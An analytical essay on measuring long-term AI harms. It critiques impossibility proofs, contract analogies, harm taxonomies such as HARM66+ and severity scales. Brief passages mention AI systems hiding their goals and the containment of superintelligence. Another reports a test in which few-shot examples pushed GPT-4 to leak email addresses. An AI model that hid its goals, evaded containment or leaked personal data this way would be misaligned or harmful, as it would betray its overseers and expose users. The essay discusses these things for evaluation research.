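Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2025 preprint that a complete specification is impossible, after considering four levels at which one might attempt it. The simplest is a list of harmful acts. Any such list will leave some out, and an entry like "cutting people open" also covers surgery. A designer could instead have the system predict whether an action will lead to harm, but the system still needs a definition to recognise harm among the consequences it predicts. A system of rules could provide that definition, but the rules will contain words such as "injury" and "consent", whose meaning people settle outside the rules, and defining those words takes more rules with the same problem. At the fourth level, Young uses information theory to argue that every method must fail, including methods nobody has thought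 of yet.

The argument uses two quantities. The entropy of a variable, H, is the average uncertainty about its value in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. The mutual information of two variables, I, is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Let O be whether a case is truly harmful, and S the specification's verdict on it. Young's claimed theorem is

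I(O; S) < H(O)

so someone who knows the specification's verdict always remains somewhat uncertain about the true one.

The proof starts from the premise that harm is external to the specification. It then assumes, without showing, that no specification can fully capture an external standard. Suppose the standard is the judgement of a panel, which finds 24 of 100 cases harmful. A lookup table that copies the panel's judgements is a specification, and the standard is external to it, since editing the table would not change those judgements. But the table's judgement S equals the panel's judgement O in every case, so I(O; S) equals H(O).

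Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, restates the theorem with the condition H(O) > 0, which is meant to express that the concept is ambiguous or depends on context. But entropy is above zero whenever some cases are harmful and others are not, however clear each case is. If the panel was unanimous about all 100 cases, the entropy is still

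H(O) = −0.24 log₂ 0.24 − 0.76 log₂ 0.76 ≈ 0.8 bits

and the lookup table is still a counterexample.

The restatement also appeals to the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information to it. If a specification works only from a description X of each case, then

I(O; S) ≤ I(O; X) ≤ H(O)

which allows all three quantities to be equal. The gap between the last two is H(O | X), the uncertainty about harm that remains for someone who knows the description. Young's strict inequality therefore holds if the description leaves it open whether some cases are harmful, but someone has to show this for a particular domain. It is plausible for the man who talked to his assistant every evening, if X contains only the transcripts, because two men with identical transcripts could have quite different social lives. It is less obvious if X also includes a contact diary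 and an account of the previous year.

Young hopes to estimate the entropy of harm from how much annotators disagree about ethical vignettes, such as cases of medical triage. This would measure the wrong thing, because the unanimous panel has no disagreement even though the entropy is 0.8 bits. Disagreement is better evidence about H(O | X), though it also reflects carelessness and badly written vignettes.

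Young's proposed score for specifications, the "safety-capability ratio", has a related problem. The score is I(O; S) divided by H(O), so a table that called every harmful case safe and every safe case harmful would score a perfect 1, because reversing its verdicts gives the true ones. A table that missed one of the 24 harmful cases would score about 0.90, whether the missed case was a bruise or a death. Young (2025) later replaced the preprint with a paper on a different problem, how to distinguish a system that hides its goals from one whose goals have drifted from what people intended.

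### Where completeness does fail

Young's conclusion still holds for many real evaluations, but for reasons that have little to do with entropy. A specification can be complete for a fixed set of cases judged by a fixed panel at a fixed time, but long-term evaluations seldom have any of these.

New situations keep arising, and AI systems create some of them. A lookup table has no entry for a kind of product that did not exist when the panel met. A general rule can cover that product, but evaluators can check the rule only against cases that people have already judged, and many rules will fit those cases yet give different answers for the next one. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) class this as a limit on induction in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems about what AI systems and their designers cannot do. This limit supports Young's conclusion better than the data processing inequality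 does, and it also implies that continuing to have people judge new cases would help.

Standards of harm also change. A specification written to the standards of 2026 might stay complete for the cases it covers, but people in 2046 will mostly want to know about harm as judged by their own standards.

Panel members may also disagree about a case they understand perfectly. Some would regard the man's quiet year as a loss and others as a reasonable choice, and a specification cannot match both views with one verdict. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* traces several impossibility theorems in ethics to situations where people pursue independent objectives that cannot be reduced to one another. An evaluator can write a specification for each view and report two figures. This discloses the disagreement and is sometimes enough, but it doesn't determine which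 figure a regulator should act on.

### No general test for harmful programs

Suppose that all this is settled and everyone agrees on exactly what counts as harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that it would still be impossible to decide in general whether a program will cause it. (A journal published their argument in 2021.) They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no single procedure answers this correctly for every program and input. The argument then goes as follows:

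1. Suppose there were a procedure, Harm, that always finishes and correctly reports whether any program will harm people when run on any input.
2. Take any program T and input D. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on D in isolation and, if that run ever ends, carries out a step that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on D.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts on D. Since this would work for every T and D, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

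A more general result, Rice's theorem, says the same about every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

These proofs rule out a procedure that is always right, always finishes, and works for every program over unlimited time. Safety evaluation can usually do without at least one of these properties. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not rule out a verdict on a particular program.

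Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" problem to show how hard such questions are, but later work on it illustrates Fox's point. Among programs of a given size that eventually halt, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the record among programs with five internal states was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps, but researchers had been unable to analyze about 40 programs that might have beaten it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state program that halts runs for more steps than the record holder. Its members used methods that dealt with large classes of programs at once, and wrote separate proofs for the hardest ones.

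Fox also disputes the use of Rice's theorem for harm. The theorem covers only properties that depend on which outputs a program gives, and harm can also depend on how the program arrives at them. Fox describes a self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board and less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that chooses well but takes a minute is dangerous, although its output is the same as a fast program's. Fox concludes that it is an open question whether such properties are decidable. The HaltHarm proof does not use Rice's theorem, so this objection does not affect it. But when there is a deadline, one can find out whether a program will choose well in time in a given situation by running it until the deadline.

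The same is true of a language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its replies. Anyone who can run it can find out what it outputs for a given input. But a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 fragments, which is too many to test them all, so evaluators have to sample. If 3,000 conversations drawn at random contain no harm, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful conversations is below about one in 1,000, as long as future conversations resemble the ones they drew from.

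Evaluators can also use a conservative test, which approves only the programs it can prove harmless. It passes no harmful program but rejects some harmless ones. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its requirements, works this way for restricted kinds of program, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling. They doubt that it could work for a superintelligence, whose input would be the state of the whole world and whose tasks might include tackling epidemics and poverty. Their objection is fair for such a system but much weaker for most products, which developers can restrict. Young's remedy is hardware limits on a robot's speed, force and reach, which hold whatever the software does. A companion app could similarly limit use to an hour an evening, though nobody has shown that this amount is harmless.

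*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes setting a limit on harm in a formal specification and using a model of the world to verify that a system meets it. Its definition of harm resembles that of Beckers and colleagues, with a default utility that the modeller supplies. A proof that the system meets the limit would be useful, but it would show that the system is safe only if the default is appropriate and the model is accurate. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that results like the undecidability of harm rule out 100% guarantees. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) suggests turning such results into design rules. Each rule would give a condition under which a system is reliable, and the condition could be computed from the system's parameters. So far this is a proposal for a research programme.

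The harmful step in HaltHarm is defined as harmful. In the isolated man's case, the program outputs only text, and any harm occurs in his social life. Before a test could decide whether the program is harmful, an evaluator would have to specify which texts count as harmful, over how many evenings, and for what kind of person.

### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have studied incomplete contracts for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, which defines what the system should pursue, to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, and economists consider such a contract usually impossible to write. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys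 the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of the situation, or because describing it would cost more than it was worth. Others concern things that a court could not verify. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each of these reasons in the design of AI systems, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, an incomplete specification of harm can still be worth writing, and the practical question is who will fill its gaps and when.

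Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate how a reward can be incomplete with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A person whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her contract in effect includes terms that courts and custom supply. Adding "do not break vases" to the reward would not be enough. The boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, which could justify breaking the vase, but the vase might also be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn.

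This approach works better for the vase than for cumulative harm. The vase breaks at a particular moment, and its owner complains. Nobody would condemn an assistant for being pleasant company for one evening, and the man might not complain even after a year of such evenings, so a system that accurately predicted condemnation would still detect nothing wrong. Courts also fill gaps only after someone brings a dispute to them. That is soon enough for a broken vase, but if a harm takes ten years to appear, millions of people may have suffered it before a court rules.

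Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which only part of a job can be measured. Paying teachers according to test scores, for example, leads them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a list of harms that defines toxic replies precisely and isolation vaguely could lead a developer whose product depends on the results to reduce toxic replies and neglect isolation. Giving toxic replies less weight than their measurability would allow may therefore protect users better overall.

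### Revising a list of harms

A catch-all entry such as "any other setback to a person's interests" makes a list of harms formally complete. The count under such an entry is hard to interpret because it rises when evaluators look harder, but the entry is still worth including as a warning. If evaluators briefly describe each case they record under it, they can see when the same unlisted harm recurs.

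A list also needs rules for revision, just as a contract can include plans for renegotiation. The rules should state what triggers a review (for instance, 5% of all recorded harms falling under the catch-all entry), who decides, and when a change takes effect. It is better to agree on these rules early, because a developer that has built its tests around one edition of a list has a reason to resist the next. Economists who study renegotiation also find that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one.

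Each revision makes it harder to compare results over time. For example, if an evaluator counts harms per 10,000 users and a second edition of the list adds isolation in 2027, the counts from the two editions cover different sets of harms.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 120 | 100 |
| Second edition | 180 | 150 |

Harm fell by a sixth under either edition. But if the evaluator uses the edition in force each year, the published figure rises by a quarter, from 120 to 150. Khan and Prithula expect the upper levels of their list to stay stable as it grows, but that would not prevent this apparent rise, because a new entry raises the total for the heading above it.

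The evaluator can avoid the error by numbering the editions, stating which one each result uses, and rescoring old records when the list changes. Rescoring works only if the records contain the relevant facts. An evaluator who kept only the first-edition counts from 2026 could never obtain the figure of 180. Keeping full transcripts and contact diaries would solve this, but storing lonely people's conversations for decades is itself a hazard.

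If rescoring is impossible, evaluators can score one year under both editions and use the ratio to convert older figures. American health statisticians scored 1996 deaths this way when the international classification of diseases changed. In the example, the ratio for 2027 is 1.5, so the 2026 figure of 120 becomes 180. That estimate is correct only because isolation made up the same share of harm in both years. If evaluators added isolation because it was spreading, its share in 2026 was probably smaller, so the estimate would be too high.

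An evaluator could also keep a short, fixed list of harms for measuring trends and a separate, up-to-date list for deciding whether a product is acceptable today. The fixed list would give comparable figures for decades, but developers would know what was on it. After they had worked on those particular harms for some years, a falling total would be weak evidence that harm as a whole was falling.

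## Harm taxonomies and how they have been tested

Evaluators seldom have to write a list of harms from scratch. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects general classifications of AI risks, and its March 2026 edition includes 74, all but five published after 2020. Many are harm taxonomies, which arrange kinds of harm in levels from broad to specific. To count harms with a taxonomy, an evaluator needs to know that different people would put the same case under the same entry. The best-known taxonomies come with little evidence of this, as does the one with the largest claims about long-term evaluation.

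### HARM66+

Khan and Prithula present their taxonomy, HARM66+, as a tool for the long-term safety evaluation of AI. They define harm as any adverse effect or damage to individuals, groups, systems or environments, whether intended or not. The definition doesn't specify what an effect must be worse than to count as harm, so an evaluator still has to choose a default to compare it with.

The top level has two domains. "Endo-human" harms affect individual people, and "exo-human" harms affect things outside them, such as ecosystems, power grids, companies and political institutions. The domains are divided into eleven categories, each with three to ten coded entries. In H.H4.03, the code for social isolation, the first H marks the endo-human domain, H4 is the category of social or relational harm, and 03 is the entry. Khan and Prithula count 66 entries, although their table has 67.

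The table below lists the categories. An irreversibility rank of 1 means hardest to reverse. The last two columns show how many of eleven ethical theories condemn each category directly, indirectly or only under certain conditions.

| Category | Entries | Irreversibility rank | Direct / indirect / conditional | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental and ecological | 5 | 1 | 6 / 0 / 5 | 2.09 |
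| Digital and technological | 8 | 7 | 2 / 3 / 6 | 1.64 |
| Physical infrastructure | 6 | 2 | 6 / 3 / 2 | 2.36 |
| Economic and corporate | 10 | 10 | 7 / 0 / 4 | 2.27 |
| Social, cultural and political | 10 | 6 | 9 / 1 / 1 | 2.73 |
| Physical or medical | 4 | 3 | 10 / 1 / 0 | 2.91 |
| Psychological and cognitive | 3 | 4 | 7 / 2 / 2 | 2.45 |
| Reputational or identity | 9 | 5 | 5 / 2 / 4 | 2.09 |
| Social or relational | 3 | 9 | 5 / 1 / 5 | 2.00 |
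| Political, legal or expressional | 4 | 8 | 7 / 0 / 4 | 2.27 |
| Financial or occupational | 5 | 11 | 5 / 0 / 6 | 1.91 |

The first five categories are exo-human and the other six are endo-human. The list divides some kinds of harm much more finely than others. Medical, social and financial privacy loss each have their own entry, while a single entry covers all harm to mental health. An evaluator who scored each incident by the number of entries it falls under would give a leak of medical and bank records twice the score of an outbreak of anxiety and depression.

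Khan and Prithula also classify who or what suffers the harm, because ethical theories weigh victims differently. Rights-based ethics, for example, gives priority to individuals, while utilitarianism adds up suffering across large groups. The seven classes are individuals, groups and communities, institutions and organisations, non-human life, natural systems, built and technological systems, and abstract or social constructs such as democratic norms, languages and shared methods of establishing truth. The taxonomy has codes for the dead, whose reputations AI can damage, and for extraterrestrial life, but none for people who have not yet been born. This is a serious omission in a taxonomy for long-term evaluation, because the victims of a slow harm may mostly be people born later.

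The irreversibility ranking puts environmental harm first, because extinct species do not come back, and financial harm last, because compensation or a new job can often repair it. But ranking whole categories hides most of the differences an evaluator cares about. Physical or medical harm, which ranks third, includes both bruises and deaths. Infrastructure ranks above it partly because a collapsing bridge can kill people, although those deaths belong in the medical category. Isolation falls in the ninth category on the grounds that people can often repair relationships, which is more plausible after a quarrel than after years of neglecting friends.

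Duration has three classes. Short-term harm is temporary and easy to recover from, medium-term harm lasts one to ten years and may be reversible, and long-term harm is permanent or lasts for generations. A harm that lasts fifteen years and then ends fits none of them well. Each class also describes reversibility, so adding a duration score to an irreversibility score would partly count reversibility twice.

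Khan and Prithula's "meta-harms" come closest to what makes long-term evaluation different from checking single replies. The name is slightly misleading, since they describe these as factors that shape how harms develop and not as harms in their own right. There are five:

- Latency: a harm appears only after a long delay, perhaps a generation.
- Compounding: harms reinforce themselves or one another.
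- Multiplicity: one system causes many kinds of harm at once.
- Scalability: a minor harm becomes severe when millions of people suffer it.
- Invisibility: the harm is hard to see.

Most of these meta-harms apply to the man who spent a year of evenings with his assistant. Seeing his friends less may have led him to talk to it more, and then to see them even less. Nobody noticed for months, and many other users may each have lost a friend or two. But Khan and Prithula give meta-harms no codes or scales and leave their analysis to future work, so an evaluator can't yet use HARM66+ to record that a harm is compounding or how fast.

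### From a case to the codes and back

Khan and Prithula illustrate the taxonomy with students who lose agency because of automated decisions. For example, a university might use AI to grade entrance essays and assign students to writing courses, and the AI might place one student in a remedial course she did not want.

Forward mapping starts from the case and looks for the matching entries. The student's loss of choice directly matches H.H5.04, loss of individual control, agency and choice. It also contributes to H.H2.03, cognitive manipulation and behavioural control, because students might learn which phrases the grader rewards and begin to write, and perhaps think, accordingly. H.H6.04, algorithmic discrimination, applies conditionally, for example if the system underrates students writing in a second language.

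In reverse mapping, the evaluator goes through the taxonomy and checks whether each entry could apply to the case. Khan and Prithula identify two further concerns this way, breach of trust (H.H4.02) and failures of due process (H.H5.02). The evaluator might now ask whether students can appeal, which nobody may have considered when the project was about grading accuracy. In a similar example, Khan and Prithula describe harms that the usual checks of data quality, bias and security would miss, including stress from unexplained judgements and declining trust in the university's qualifications.

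The reverse step is the more useful of the two, but its results depend on who carries it out. Khan and Prithula do not explain why the search should stop at trust and due process, when educational disruption (A.E5.01) seems at least as relevant to a student in the wrong course. They also give no rule for deciding whether an entry applies directly, contributes, or applies conditionally, so two careful analysts could produce different maps.

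To get from H.H5.04 to a score for the university, an evaluator would still need:

1. a rule for deciding whether a student has lost agency, and how much;
2. an instrument, such as a survey or a count of placements that students could not refuse;
3. the exposure, meaning how many students the system placed over how many terms;
4. a default, such as placement by a lecturer;
5. a severity for this student's loss, since the published ranks describe whole categories;
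6. weights for victim, irreversibility and duration, with a formula for combining them.

Khan and Prithula partly address the sixth step. They describe how much irreversibility and duration matter under each ethical theory, and they score duration from 1 to 3. They do not give a formula or apply the scores to a case.

### The evidence for HARM66+

According to Khan and Prithula, HARM66+ can accommodate every harm in more than 1,500 incidents from AIAAIC's database, 13 categories of social risk from a review of 1,781 documents, and the harms imagined in 16 major works of science fiction. They publish no coding data for these comparisons and do not report how often coders agreed. Even a published mapping would be weak evidence, because a taxonomy whose only category was "harm" would also accommodate every incident.

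Khan and Prithula also describe a "non-reducibility test". For each category, they asked whether removing it would leave some morally important harms that the remaining categories could not express. All eleven passed, and they conclude that the categories are orthogonal, meaning that each captures something separate. This doesn't follow, because two overlapping categories can both be necessary if each covers some cases the other misses. The test also can't reveal a harm that no category covers, and they apparently made the judgements themselves.

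The entries overlap. Fraud appears under both economic and corporate harm (A.E4.01) and financial or occupational harm (H.H6.03). Political oppression also has entries in both domains (A.E5.06 and H.H5.03), as does the loss of work. The two oppression entries could record different harms, since oppression harms a political system as well as its citizens, but coders still need a rule for whether to record one harm or two. Without one, a change of coder could double the number of frauds recorded in a report.

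The comparison with eleven ethical theories is meant to show that the taxonomy does not depend on one view of morality. Each theory receives a rating for its view of each category: direct, indirect or conditional condemnation, or neutrality. The published means fit scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Khan and Prithula then appear to test each mean against zero with the usual statistic:

t = mean ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √11)

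The paper reports strong consensus on a category if the mean is at least 2 and the p-value is below 0.05, and moderate consensus if the mean is at least 1.5. Nine categories have strong consensus and two have moderate consensus.

No theory received a neutral rating for any category, so every score was at least 1 and a significant result was almost guaranteed. Without neutral ratings, the weakest possible result comes from three direct and eight conditional ratings, which still give t ≈ 5.5 and a p-value of about 0.0003.

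A significant result shows only that the average rating is above neutral, not that the theories agree with one another. Six theories condemn environmental harm directly and five only conditionally, which is the widest possible spread for eleven scores between 1 and 3. Only 25 of the 55 pairs of theories share a rating. Khan and Prithula nevertheless report a strong consensus. The p-values are also hard to interpret, because the theories were selected rather than randomly sampled.

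Anyone who accepts the ratings can still draw a more modest conclusion without a significance test, which is that each of the eleven theories gives some ground for objecting to each of the eleven categories. This supports including the categories but doesn't help a coder choose between them.

### Taxonomies built in other ways

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, built a taxonomy for AIAAIC's database. A working group of more than 25 volunteers surveyed about 50 people on how they used the database, read earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, and asked outside experts for comments. The group then tested drafts on 39 real incidents, making more than 1,000 annotations over nine rounds in early 2024 and revising the definitions they disagreed on. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm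 and 69 specific harms. A coder can assign several harms to an incident and marks each as actual or potential. Abercrombie and colleagues do not claim that the harms are mutually exclusive. They list damage to personal health and damage to public health separately, explaining that the first concerns individuals and the second communities.

To measure agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much coders disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

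alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If coders disagreed on 20% of comparisons when chance would produce disagreement on 74%, alpha would be about 0.73. Abercrombie and colleagues expect the average alpha to rise as the taxonomy improves, but they give no value for it in their account of the testing. A rise could also come from the volunteers learning how the others think, since they meet every fortnight. Nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy when it was published. The test used fewer incidents than the taxonomy has entries, so some entries probably had little or no testing. Such small tests are common. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists 41 incidents for the framework of the AI Incident Database, another public collection,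 and about 100 for the framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington.

Slattery and colleagues worked from literature instead of incidents, extracting 1,725 risks from 74 sources for their database, the MIT AI Risk Repository. To classify these risks, they revised an existing taxonomy until nearly all of them fitted. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and covers 1,506 of the risks. Most of the rest were too vague to classify or did not count as risks. They also classified risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The last distinction is of little use for long-term evaluation, because a harm on the first day after release and one that takes thirty years to appear both count as "post-deployment".

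Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have every risk extracted and coded twice, and that they have not checked whether independent users can classify new risks consistently. The repository also leaves out likelihood and severity. The number of sources that mention a risk therefore indicates how much people have written about it, but is little evidence of how common or serious it is.

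Slattery and colleagues adapted their domains from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), in which Laura Weidinger and colleagues set out 21 risks in six areas and described the mechanisms that could produce harm in each area. A later version separates observed risks from anticipated ones, which is useful for harms that may take decades to appear. Renee Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and proposed five broad types of harm, including unfair allocation of resources and damage to relations between people. Both groups take a sociotechnical view, in which harm arises from the combination of a model, its users and the setting in which they use it.

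The most informative reliability figures for this family of taxonomies come from researchers who adapted them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took their broad categories from Weidinger and Shelby, added harms specific to children, and coded 1,331 incidents. Two team members coded a random sample of 150, with an alpha of 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure behind it. By Krippendorff's convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. In 8.4% of all the incidents, the reports did not contain enough information to assign a category of harm to the individual child.

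These figures are the best indication of how much coders will agree, although they do not test the original taxonomies and coders from outside the team might agree less. They suggest that people can apply broad categories of harm fairly consistently, but not consistently enough to detect small changes. The coders will also change over a twenty-year evaluation, and a new team that interpreted two categories slightly differently could produce an apparent trend.

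Software could classify incidents more consistently than people do. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes some random variation, but it would not catch a mistake the model makes every time.

### Separating risks from mechanisms

Coders sometimes disagree because taxonomies list harms alongside the factors that contribute to them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives the example of lists that put "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". In a single incident, biased data can lead to a discriminatory outcome, and a lack of team diversity may be why nobody noticed the problem. A coder who has to choose one entry could reasonably choose any of the three. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*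 (2026) similarly distinguishes taxonomies that classify why an incident occurred from those that classify what harm it did.

Each entry in the taxonomy used by Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, names a risk, meaning a kind of harm in the abstract, and lists the mechanisms through which it can occur in a separate field. For worse outcomes among protected groups, the mechanisms include poorer service for some groups and designs that exclude people with disabilities. Auditors test each mechanism separately. The July 2026 edition has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 risks, and draws on audits of more than fifty systems. Eticas splits an entry if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two entries if auditors would always test them together.

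Eticas uses leaks of personal data to show how an entry is graded, drawing on published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model had email addresses in its context, and the testers measured how often it disclosed them. It never did so when simply asked. After one example of a model disclosing an address, the rate was 51%, and after three examples it was 84%. Eticas converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the highest severity determines the grade, which is E, the worst. Eticas treats leaks of data memorised during training as a separate mechanism, which allows a different threshold. The user does not know that the model holds this data, and the top severity starts at a rate of 30% instead of 60%.

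This method supplies several steps missing from HARM66+, but it only grades a hazard. Nobody in the test had an address exposed to a stranger, and the grade doesn't indicate how many people would be harmed in a year of use. The worst result determines the grade, so a more thorough audit can only lower it or leave it unchanged. This makes grades from audits of different depth hard to compare. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the thresholds a first calibration and don't report how well auditors agree. Eticas also sells audits and keeps most of its thresholds private, so outsiders can't fully check the method.

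### Loss of agency in three taxonomies

HARM66+, AIAAIC's taxonomy and the MIT AI Risk Repository each have an entry that fits the student's loss of agency, but the entries are under quite different headings.

| Taxonomy | Heading | What the entry covers | Neighbouring entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM66+ | Political, legal or expressional harm | An individual's loss of control, agency and choice | Wrongful legal action, political oppression |
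| AIAAIC | Autonomy | Loss of a person's, group's or organisation's ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals | Identity theft, loss of copyright |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human-computer interaction | People delegating key decisions to AI, or AI decisions that reduce human control | Overreliance on AI |

These differences affect how many people an evaluator counts as harmed. Suppose the university's system places 1,000 students, which lecturers used to do. It refuses 150 of them the course they asked for, and 40 of those can no longer take the degree they had planned. Under the MIT wording, an evaluator could count all 1,000, because the university has delegated a key decision about each of them. Under the HARM66+ entry, the evaluator would probably count the 150 who lost a choice. Under the AIAAIC definition, the clearest cases are the 40 who can no longer pursue their goal.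 If lecturers would have refused the same 150 requests, none of the three figures measures what the system changed.

Totals for the broader headings are even less comparable. AIAAIC's database counts copyright disputes as "autonomy" harms, so a wave of them could raise that total. Jiao and colleagues use "autonomy" for a case near Baltimore in which armed police handcuffed a student after an AI system mistook his bag of crisps for a gun, whereas AIAAIC's taxonomy lists loss of liberty separately, under human rights. Eticas's Autonomy and Agency category covers overreliance, loss of skills and loss of human control, but Eticas has not yet published it or developed tests for it.

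Researchers can also leave out agency when they turn a category into a test. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) compiles six categories of risk to children, including education, from the guidelines of three expert organisations. From 13 education incidents, Kong used a language model to generate 65 unsafe requests, such as asking for a way to cheat in a maths test. Of these, 37 concerned cheating and 12 a lack of critical thinking. Three safety filters from Meta flagged only about half of the 65. This finding is useful for assessing the filters, but the test doesn't measure whether students think or choose less for themselves. Such a test also couldn't cover a placement system, because students never send it a request.

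### What taxonomies are good for without scores

A taxonomy that nobody can score may still be worth having, partly because people often use the same word for different harms. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not watch its citizens. With a shared list, a regulator and a developer who both promise to protect privacy may discover that they have promised different things.

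The stronger reason to use a taxonomy is that it helps people find what they have left out. The classifications that Slattery and colleagues reviewed cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains. Only 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% discuss the welfare of AI systems. Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their taxonomy against twelve risk areas from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covered seven directly and four in part, but had no category for intellectual property. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to measurement by mapping nearly 800 measures of the ethical and social effects of AI to the hazards and harms they address. Most of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and for each type of harm researchers had considered only a narrow set of hazards.

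The faults that make a taxonomy bad for counting harms matter much less in this kind of search. Overlapping entries give the university's evaluator two chances to notice that students cannot appeal, and an irrelevant entry wastes only a few minutes of her time. Coders do not need to agree, since a concern that only one of them raises may still be worth investigating. HARM66+ is a reasonable choice for this purpose, and its breadth is an advantage.

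A search of this kind can still give false assurance. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist during design reviews, and a team that ticks all 24 may believe it has considered every harm. But they compiled the repository from other people's lists, so it is likely to omit any harm that all those lists omit. Abercrombie and colleagues add that classifying harms can be wasted effort if nobody acts on the result. A developer could record social isolation as "considered" after a five-minute discussion, and the entry would look the same as one backed by a year-long study of users.

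## Putting harms of different kinds on one scale

An evaluator using a taxonomy might find that one version of an assistant led to one death and 100 cases of depression, and that the next version led to 400 cases of depression and no deaths. To work out which version did more harm, she has to decide how many cases of depression are as bad as a death. Evaluators often avoid making this comparison directly by rating each harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and then adding or averaging the ratings. The result can depend on numbers that nobody has justified, even though this method feels more objective than weighing a death against an illness.

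### What severity ratings can support

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order. A harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but it might be slightly or a thousand times worse. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as between 20°C and 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so six deaths are twice as many as three.

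Ratings from 1 to 5 are usually ordinal, so any other increasing numbers would describe the same order. Suppose systems A and B cause ten harms each. All of A's are at level 3, while B has eight at level 2 and two at level 5.

| Numbers given to levels 1 to 5 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 30 | 26 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 40 | 48 |

System A looks worse with the first set of numbers and system B with the second. The averages reverse too, since each system caused ten harms. B has the higher total whenever the step from level 3 to level 5 is more than four times as large as the step from level 2 to level 3, and the ratings can't be used to determine whether it is.

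Sometimes an evaluator can rank two systems without assigning numbers to the severity levels. She counts each system's harms at or above each level. If one system has at least as many as the other at every level, its total is at least as high for any positive numbers that increase with severity. This test can't rank A and B, because A has more harms at level 3 or above and B has more at level 5. She could also compare medians, which depend only on order, but B's median would be 2 however severe its two worst harms were.

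An interval scale of severity would let evaluators compare systems by average severity, but not by total severity. Adding a constant to every severity doesn't change how systems rank by average, but it raises the total more for systems that caused more harms, so it can change how they rank by total. An evaluator who wants to compare totals therefore needs a ratio scale.

Risk assessors run into a similar problem when they multiply a 1-to-5 rating for probability by a 1-to-5 rating for severity. A likely nuisance (5 × 1) and an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) both score 5, even if the catastrophe is a million times worse and only a thousand times less likely. Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that risk matrices, which combine ratings like these, can give the larger of two risks the lower rating.

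### Disability-adjusted life years

Epidemiologists have a measure that puts death and illness on a ratio scale. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which Christopher Murray, Alan Lopez and colleagues began in the early 1990s. One DALY is the loss of one year of full health. The calculation has three steps:

1. Years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death.
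2. Years lived with disability = cases × average duration in years × disability weight.
3. DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability.

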